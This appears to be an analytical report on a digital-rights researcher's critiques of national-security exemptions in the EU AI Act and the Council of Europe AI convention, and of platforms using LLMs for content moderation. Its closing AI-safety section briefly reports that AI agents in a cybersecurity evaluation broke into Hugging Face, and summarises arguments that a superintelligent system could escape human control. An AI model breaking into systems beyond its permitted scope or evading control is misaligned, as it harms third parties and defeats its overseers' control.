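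Serbia passed a law in 2021 that brought algorithms into decisions on welfare benefits. Campaigners said it could discriminate against Roma people in particular. After complaints, the country's equality commissioner asked to examine the algorithm, but the government refused on national security grounds. This case is more worrying than BOSCO because the refusal stopped a public watchdog from doing its job. However, the AI Act does not bind Serbia's government, because the country is a candidate for EU membership and not yet a member.

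The two cases show that governments will stretch the term to cover welfare software, but they are weaker evidence that Article 2 would allow this.

### Cases where the authors fear it might happen

Hungary's parliament banned Pride events in March 2025 and allowed the police to identify participants with face recognition. ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the European Commission to act against Hungary for breaching the AI Act and the Charter. Budapest Pride went ahead that June despite the ban, and the police later said they would not fine attendees. When Prabu and Wisniak wrote in February 2026, Hungary had not invoked national security.

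Hungary would have trouble invoking national security, because a peaceful parade does not threaten to destabilise the state. Joining a banned march is also far less serious than the crimes for which the Act allows live face recognition. Hungary has a better defence in the Act's definition of "real-time", which covers immediate identification and short delays. If the police search recorded footage several days later, the ban on live face recognition does not apply, and the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Marchers could therefore lose the Act's protection even if Hungary never invokes national security.

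At the 2024 Paris Olympics, France used AI cameras to detect "abnormal behaviour" in crowds. Officials justified them on grounds of public security, which Article 2 does not exempt. ECNL and other groups had argued that the Act would prohibit the cameras. Their argument looks doubtful under the final text, because the ban on live recognition covers systems that identify people by comparing them with a database, and software that only flags a sudden rush towards an exit does not identify anyone. The bans also did not take effect until February 2025, after the Games.

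Prabu and Wisniak have similar fears about Serbia's purchase of face recognition software from the Swedish company Griffeye, and about the software France uses to flag suspicious airline passengers. The French software uses passengers' routes and methods of payment. EU law forbids using ethnicity or religion directly, but a route can roughly indicate either. France would ordinarily have to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights, but could avoid this by classing it as a national security tool.

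### Is Article 2 a "free pass"?

Prabu and Wisniak write that Article 2 "effectively gives governments a free pass". The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group, went further, writing that governments would "have the power" to track people in public spaces from 2 February 2025. But the Article 2 exemption leaves governments' powers as they were. A security service still needs a basis in national law and must respect the European Convention on Human Rights.

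Governments justify the exemption mainly by pointing to the EU Treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble also cites the operational needs of security agencies and the national rules that already govern them. For military AI, it adds that international law is a more suitable framework.

The Treaty makes some exemption unavoidable. The EU would struggle to justify telling an intelligence service how to test software it built for its own use. ECNL objected in 2023 that a blanket exemption went further than the Treaty required, and the Court's rulings support that objection where private companies are involved. Operational secrecy is a good reason not to publish a list of surveillance tools, but it is a weaker reason to exempt them from the rules, because the Act already has a closed register for the police, and a judge or specialist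 regulator could examine intelligence tools in private.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build separate products for national security, because selling one compliant system to both police and intelligence services is cheaper. This should improve the software, but it does little to protect a protester whom an intelligence service wants to identify, because the Act does not require the service to consider whether it should identify them.

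"Free pass" is therefore too strong for the police and welfare offices, which cannot escape the Act just by citing national security, but it is fairly accurate for intelligence services. Wisniak worries most about the cases in between, where the government initially decides what counts as national security. People can challenge that decision only if they learn that the system exists. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over Pegasus, spyware that several European governments used, as a bad precedent.

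National parliaments could close much of the gap because the Treaty leaves national security to member states. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan calls on Slovenia to adopt stricter safeguards and open oversight. National safeguards seem more achievable than rewriting Article 2, though they would protect people only in countries whose governments are willing to limit themselves.

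### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. States outside Europe can also join. The convention needed five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

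Under Article 3(2), states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. This exemption is broader than the AI Act's, because the convention doesn't require the activity to serve national security "exclusively". These activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. A separate provision excludes national defence altogether.

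The condition about human rights law gives Wisniak's side a useful argument, but it adds little protection. Council of Europe members must already comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for national security, so they would be liable for abusive surveillance with or without the new treaty. The exemption lets them avoid the treaty's more specific duties, such as assessing risks and documenting systems so that people can challenge decisions.

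The treaty also gives states flexibility over private companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf, so a state can't avoid it by hiring a contractor. For all other companies, a state may either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". A government could probably argue that voluntary guidelines are enough.

ECNL has since tried to fill the gap with guidance. According to ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation*, it helped shape a Council of Europe handbook on AI and human rights, including the chapter on law enforcement and public security, which covers intelligence services and counterterrorism. ECNL says the handbook includes its recommendations and calls it the first policy framework to address the "national security loophole". The handbook could help judges and officials who want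 to apply human rights law to AI, but it cannot compel governments to do so.

### AI in counterterrorism

Wisniak opposed such exemptions before the AI Act was finished. In October 2022 she wrote *Emerging Tech Has a Front-Row Seat at India-Hosted UN Counterterrorism Meeting* for Just Security, about a Security Council committee's meeting on terrorism and technology. The article is mostly about the UN. In it she argues that there is "little to no evidence" that new technologies prevent terrorism, while there is evidence that they harm people's rights.

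She cites an investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, which found that many claims about the effectiveness of biometric systems in Iraq, Afghanistan and Israel/Palestine lacked support. She also describes how governments have used biometrics to watch protesters and dissidents in India, Mexico, Turkey, Uganda and Thailand. She concludes that states should assess a technology's effects and consult affected people before using it. She writes that "no blanket exemption" for counterterrorism or national security could meet the usual human rights test of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

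Ruchira Kamboj, the Indian diplomat who chaired the committee, took a more favourable view. She said in UN News' *UN counter-terrorism body backs innovations to fight digital terror* (2022) that new technology can be "a very effective and powerful tool" if states fully respect human rights law. Wisniak could accept that condition. They disagree mainly over the burden of proof, because Wisniak wants evidence that a tool works before a state uses it.

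Her standard is reasonable for a system that scans thousands of people, because a restriction that achieves nothing cannot be necessary. But a lack of public evidence does not show that the tools fail. Security services rarely publish their successes, and terrorist attacks are so uncommon that even a useful system would have few to prevent.

The evidence of harm also has limits. ECNL's *CT and Tech* (2023), the collective study Wisniak previewed in her article, covers Jordan and Ukraine as well as the five countries above. ECNL chose the seven because they had reported problems with both counterterrorism and technology, so the study can show how governments abuse these tools but not how often governments in general do so.

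Wisniak returned to the subject in 2024 in *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a Just Security article written with Matt Mahmoudi. They argue that debate about existential risk neglects the people most affected by AI, and call for governing AI through existing human rights law. They also complain that the AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and similar initiatives either "lack teeth" or exempt the uses that cause the worst harm.

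The UN Special Rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights has since taken a similar but milder position. In a 2025 paper quoted in Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, by Tomaso Falchetta and Romain Lanneau, the Rapporteur considers laws like the AI Act promising as long as they avoid "excessive exceptions" for national security, policing and borders. This leaves room for some exceptions, and so for the Treaty's limits on what the EU can regulate.

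Falchetta and Lanneau argue that security uses need stricter controls than other AI because the possible harm includes unlawful detention and killing. General human rights law already covers these uses, as governments often reply, but *Human Rights related to AI in Counterterrorism* (2026) finds that states still lack clear guidance on how that law applies to AI. An official may not know whether a particular system is lawful until a court decides, and the people under surveillance may never learn that they have a case.

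## What does she ask of companies that build and use language models?

Protesters depend on private platforms as well as governments, because a platform can remove the post that tells people where to meet. In the ECNL report *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Wisniak (2025) examines what happens when platforms use large language models (LLMs) to decide which posts to remove. She supports using LLMs to explain decisions to users and to help human moderators, but opposes letting the models remove posts on their own.

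### How she worked

The research took about a year. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a later account of the project, says it involved reading more than 200 papers, mainly in computer science. Wisniak also consulted Meta's human rights team, safety engineers at Discord, researchers at Google's Jigsaw unit and outside experts. She told Hendrix that much of the work was imagining harms and then asking engineers and others whether they could happen. Several platforms spoke to her only off the record and gave vague answers, so she often could not tell where they were already using LLMs.

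In the same interview she said she was handing platforms an impact assessment "on a silver platter". That somewhat overstates what the report offers, because it does not follow the method of a human rights impact assessment. It covers a whole sector, so each platform would still have to study its own product.

Her findings on accuracy, languages and chatbots' mistakes about elections are based on other researchers' measurements. She mostly infers her claims about protests, appeals and the spread of errors between platforms from how the technology works, and supports them with examples from older systems.

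### Accuracy

The report cites *LLM-Mod* (2024), in which Kolla, Chandrasekharan and colleagues tested an LLM as a moderator. The model correctly left alone 92.3 per cent of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1 per cent of those that broke the rules. Wisniak concludes that platforms need independent audits.

Those rates date from May 2024, and models have improved greatly since. To see how much this matters, suppose a platform receives ten million posts a day and 1 per cent of them break its rules. The right-hand column uses invented rates for a much better model.

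| | Rates from *LLM-Mod* | A much better model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-breaking posts caught | 43.1% | 95% |
| Acceptable posts left alone | 92.3% | 99.5% |
| Rule-breaking posts missed each day | 56,900 | 5,000 |
| Acceptable posts flagged each day | 762,300 | 49,500 |

The better model makes over 90 per cent fewer mistakes of both kinds. But if the platform removes everything the model flags, it still takes down 49,500 acceptable posts every day, about a third of all removals. Whether that is tolerable depends on the alternative. Human moderators also make mistakes, and Wisniak accepts that LLMs can outperform them at some tasks. In mid-2025 she told Hendrix that automated removal was too risky "at least today", so her objection could weaken as models improve.

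Companies had already published better results than *LLM-Mod*. Researchers at Google reported in 2024 that LLM verdicts could match human ones 90 per cent of the time on a set of 50,000 comments. Wisniak replied that she knew of no independent study confirming such claims. At a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting, she nevertheless said that LLMs generally handle context better than older software and are more accurate, according to Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025).

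In 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, called automated moderation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech, but wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether AI will make it more precise. EFF has long criticised automated removal, so it is not neutral, but it acknowledges that AI could reduce mistaken removals.

### Languages

Language models learn mostly from English text. Developers have far less text in languages such as Amharic and Haitian Creole, and Wisniak notes that much of it is machine-translated or comes from religious texts and Wikipedia. A model trained on this text may miss how people actually insult or threaten each other. She also cites the "curse of multilinguality", a 2020 finding that developers have to trade performance in one language against performance in another.

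Her sources on languages date from 2020 to 2024. Developers have since built much more capable models, which should ease the trade-off between languages. Better models do less to fix the shortage of good examples, particularly of hate speech, and of tests written by native speakers. In 2026 EFF pointed to persistent inequities, citing research by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) on four languages with little training data. That research covers how platforms moderate in practice, so it cannot show how well the newest models would perform if platforms used them.

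Where companies spend their money is also part of the problem. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital rights group, told the same forum session that in 2021 Meta had software to detect hate speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta's platforms removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew.

Wisniak wants platforms to work with smaller projects run by speakers of these languages. Her main example is InkubaLM, a small model for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu. In 2024 it performed comparably to larger models at translation and at judging whether a text is positive or negative. Neither task involves recognising threats, and the larger models have since improved. She says many of the platforms she spoke to had never heard of such projects, whose data they could add to their own systems.

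### How one error could reach many platforms

What worries Wisniak most is that a few companies could end up setting the limits of speech across the internet. She describes a process with several steps:

1. A developer such as Meta, OpenAI or Google trains a base model on vast amounts of text and adjusts its answers.
2. The model picks up assumptions along the way, for example about which groups are terrorists.
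3. A platform without its own LLM licenses or downloads this model. It then trains the model further on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning, or writes its rules into the model's instructions.
4. The platform corrects the errors it notices and leaves the rest.
5. Other platforms adapt the same model, and the same errors appear there.

She gives the hypothetical example of Meta's Llama model treating posts in support of Palestinians as terrorist content. A small platform that moderates with Llama would then remove those posts too, even if its own rules allow them, unless it found and corrected the bias.

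The evidence covers only the beginning of this process. Wisniak supports the example with an opinion from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, and with her own submission to it. Both concern "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta removed every post that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. But the word has several meanings, and news reports use it too.

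In *Submission to Policy Advisory Opinion 2023-01* (2023), Wisniak, with Moussa and York of EFF, asked for a narrower rule under which Meta would remove such posts only if they also contained praise, support or a signal of violence. They wanted software to flag those posts for human review and never to remove them automatically. As a warning, they cited a 2017 case in which Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", reportedly leading to his arrest.

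In March 2024, the Oversight Board agreed that the blanket ban was disproportionate. It recommended removal only when a post showed a signal of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. It asked Meta to explain how its automated removal system works and to publish results that outsiders could compare across languages. It did not ask Meta to stop using the system.

The case shows that Meta removed too much Arabic speech under a rule its staff had written, but not that an LLM learned the same bias or passed it to another platform. Researchers could test this by giving the same Arabic posts to several platforms' systems and checking whether those built on the same model make the same mistakes.

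Wisniak told Hendrix that, to her knowledge, this dynamic was new, though her 2023 submission had described something similar. Large platforms share a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist material, so one wrong entry can lead many of them to remove the same file. An LLM could do more damage because it also classifies posts nobody has seen before.

Moderation may be less uniform than Wisniak fears. She herself thinks platforms are unlikely to rely entirely on one provider soon. A platform can also override some of the model's assumptions by putting its own detailed rules into the instructions. And corrections spread as errors do, so a developer that fixes a bias against Palestinians could improve moderation on every platform that installs the new version.

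### Protests and crises

LLMs learn from patterns in text, and protesters often say things that rarely appear in that text. Wisniak argues that movements which organise in secret appear little in training data, while the press reports violent protests more than peaceful ones. Software might therefore classify "destroy them", written in anger about a government, as a threat. In a war, people may start using new slurs that were not in the model's training data.

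This is plausible, but a model won't necessarily misjudge a subject because it is rare. Wisniak notes in her technical chapter that LLMs can handle new tasks from instructions or a few examples. A moderator could add a new slur to the instructions on the day it appears, whereas older software would need retraining. Wisniak also accepts that platforms could reduce the problem by fine-tuning models on their own examples of protest posts.

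Her examples of actual harm involve older systems and company decisions. For instance, Facebook drew criticism for taking down information about protests as soon as anyone called for violence, which may have suppressed conservative movements. Wisniak objects that one person's threat does not justify silencing a whole group.

In a clearer case, Fatafta told the forum that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its software needed to hide comments from Palestine as hate speech from about 85 per cent to 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, the software could hide a comment with an estimated 75 per cent chance of being acceptable. A more accurate model would not have prevented this, because Meta chose the threshold.

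### Who answers an appeal?

When a platform moderates content with another company's LLM, Wisniak asks for more work on which company causes a harm, contributes to it or is merely linked to it under the UN Guiding Principles. Suppose a platform removes an announcement for a march and the organiser appeals. If the platform built its own software, its engineers can look for the fault and retrain the software. If it uses another company's LLM, they may only be able to change the instructions. The developer can then blame the platform's instructions, and the platform can blame the model.

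In the EU, the organiser at least knows whom to contact, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions. Getting the fault fixed is harder, so Wisniak advises platforms to negotiate for performance standards, a right to audit the model and clear liability for harm in their contracts with developers.

An LLM could write the explanation and might point to the two minutes of an hour-long video that broke the rules. But its explanation may not match the real reason for the removal, in which case the organiser would be arguing against the wrong point.

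### Elections and false information

Wisniak doubts that LLMs can reliably identify false information. They may invent facts, and without access to current sources they cannot check a claim about yesterday's events. A moderator who asks an LLM about an unfamiliar story could get a convincing but false answer.

Wisniak cites research by Democracy Reporting International, which found that chatbots gave people wrong registration deadlines and misleading voting instructions before the 2024 European Parliament elections. Some declined such questions in English but still answered incorrectly in other languages. These are real failures, but the chatbots were advising voters rather than moderating posts. An LLM that can search official websites should also do better, and Wisniak describes one experimental system that checks posts against sources it retrieves.

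She also worries that governments could use generative AI to flood platforms with propaganda, or use LLMs to find and censor dissent. Labels for AI-generated content might not help much, because they can wrongly mark genuine journalism as artificial and make readers distrust everything. Before an election, she would prefer platforms to use AI to suggest an official website when someone is about to post a false claim about voting.

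Others are less worried about propaganda. Access Now wrote in 2024 that generative AI did not seem to influence election results as much as targeted advertising did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* similarly weighs fears about AI against the limits of mass persuasion. Neither point addresses Wisniak's concern about moderation, because a platform that removes accurate information about voting could do harm even if propaganda changes few votes.

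### What she wants companies and lawmakers to do

Wisniak told Hendrix that the most promising uses of LLMs concern procedure rather than content.

| Use of an LLM | Her view | Her condition or concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting a rewording before someone posts abuse | In favour | Users should not feel that the platform is watching them type |
| Telling users why a post was removed and how to appeal | In favour | The explanation must be accurate |
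| Sorting appeals | In favour | A person must decide the outcome |
| Giving moderators summaries and second opinions | In favour | Moderators make the final decision |
| Letting users set their own filters | Cautiously in favour | Filters may need personal data and narrow what people see |
| Removing posts automatically | Against | Errors fall most heavily on marginalised groups |

She does not believe that LLMs will necessarily make moderators' lives better. She argues that platforms want to cut costs, and that if they cared about moderators' wellbeing, they would hire more of them and pay them properly. EFF gives more weight to sparing people from horrific material, although it adds that the workers who train the models have to look at similar content.

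Wisniak asks developers and platforms to assess their effects on human rights before they release a system and for as long as they use it. She wants them to involve outside groups and open the results to public review, and she wants lawmakers to make these assessments compulsory. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment would not meet this demand, because content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. She also asks developers to set human rights conditions for their customers, and platforms to avoid depending on a single model.

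She wants the law to guarantee human review and a right to appeal, and to make platforms disclose how they use LLMs and how accurate the models are. She does not want a special law on LLM moderation, and she opposes any law that would require platforms to use it without human oversight. A law that gives platforms only an hour to remove problematic posts can have this effect indirectly, because they will have to rely on software and will remove acceptable posts as well.

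Human review is the most expensive of these demands. In the earlier example, the weaker model flags about 805,000 posts a day. If a moderator can check 500 a day, the platform needs about 1,600 moderators on duty every day. With the better model, which flags about 145,000 posts, it needs about 290. More accurate models therefore weaken Wisniak's argument that automated removal is too inaccurate, but they also make human review, her alternative, more affordable.

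### AI safety

Wisniak asks policymakers to focus on "documented harms—not industry hype". By hype she mainly means the promise that LLMs will solve content moderation. She also criticises tests of "AI safety", many of which are translated directly from English. A model could pass such a test in Indonesian and still miss an insult that only Indonesians use.

Wisniak also wants affected communities to help make models safer, because testers who share one background may overlook what would harm someone else. This work includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind the raters prefer. She told Hendrix that the people who do this work are usually Stanford graduates or come from Silicon Valley and similar elite circles, and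 that she had never heard of anyone inviting marginalised groups.

Her evidence for this is mostly what people in the field have told her, and her own report complicates it. Wisniak writes that companies outsource much of the labelling of training data to underpaid workers in poorer countries, and cites a *Time* investigation into Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour making ChatGPT less toxic. So people outside Silicon Valley already do a lot of this work. But she adds that small, culturally similar groups usually write the guidelines these workers must follow, so the workers seem to lack influence. Her argument would be stronger if it focused on who writes those guidelines.

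Neither the report's summary nor its recommendations discuss extreme risks such as human extinction. Wisniak's explicit statement on these risks is her 2024 Just Security article with Matt Mahmoudi, which objected to the debate about existential risk on grounds of priorities. Her report continues that argument by concentrating on present harms. She did not avoid people who work on extreme risks, though. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), the page that introduced the report, thanks a member of Stanford AI Alignment, a group concerned with making AI follow human intentions.

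People who worry about extreme risks reply that some harms would be too severe to wait until they are documented. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes their argument that a superintelligent system with goals opposed to ours could act too quickly for anyone to stop it. It quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse: "some solutions need to be started well in advance". In a later example, which Wisniak could not have cited, the evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July.

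Wisniak also relies on foresight. She imagined harms to protesters before anyone had measured them, and she wants companies to assess their systems before release. She could still argue that harms resembling past abuses deserve more attention than harms with no precedent, especially when money is limited. AlgorithmWatch notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. But if she accepts an engineer's judgement that a harm to protesters is plausible, she needs a further reason to dismiss similar judgements about AI systems escaping human control.
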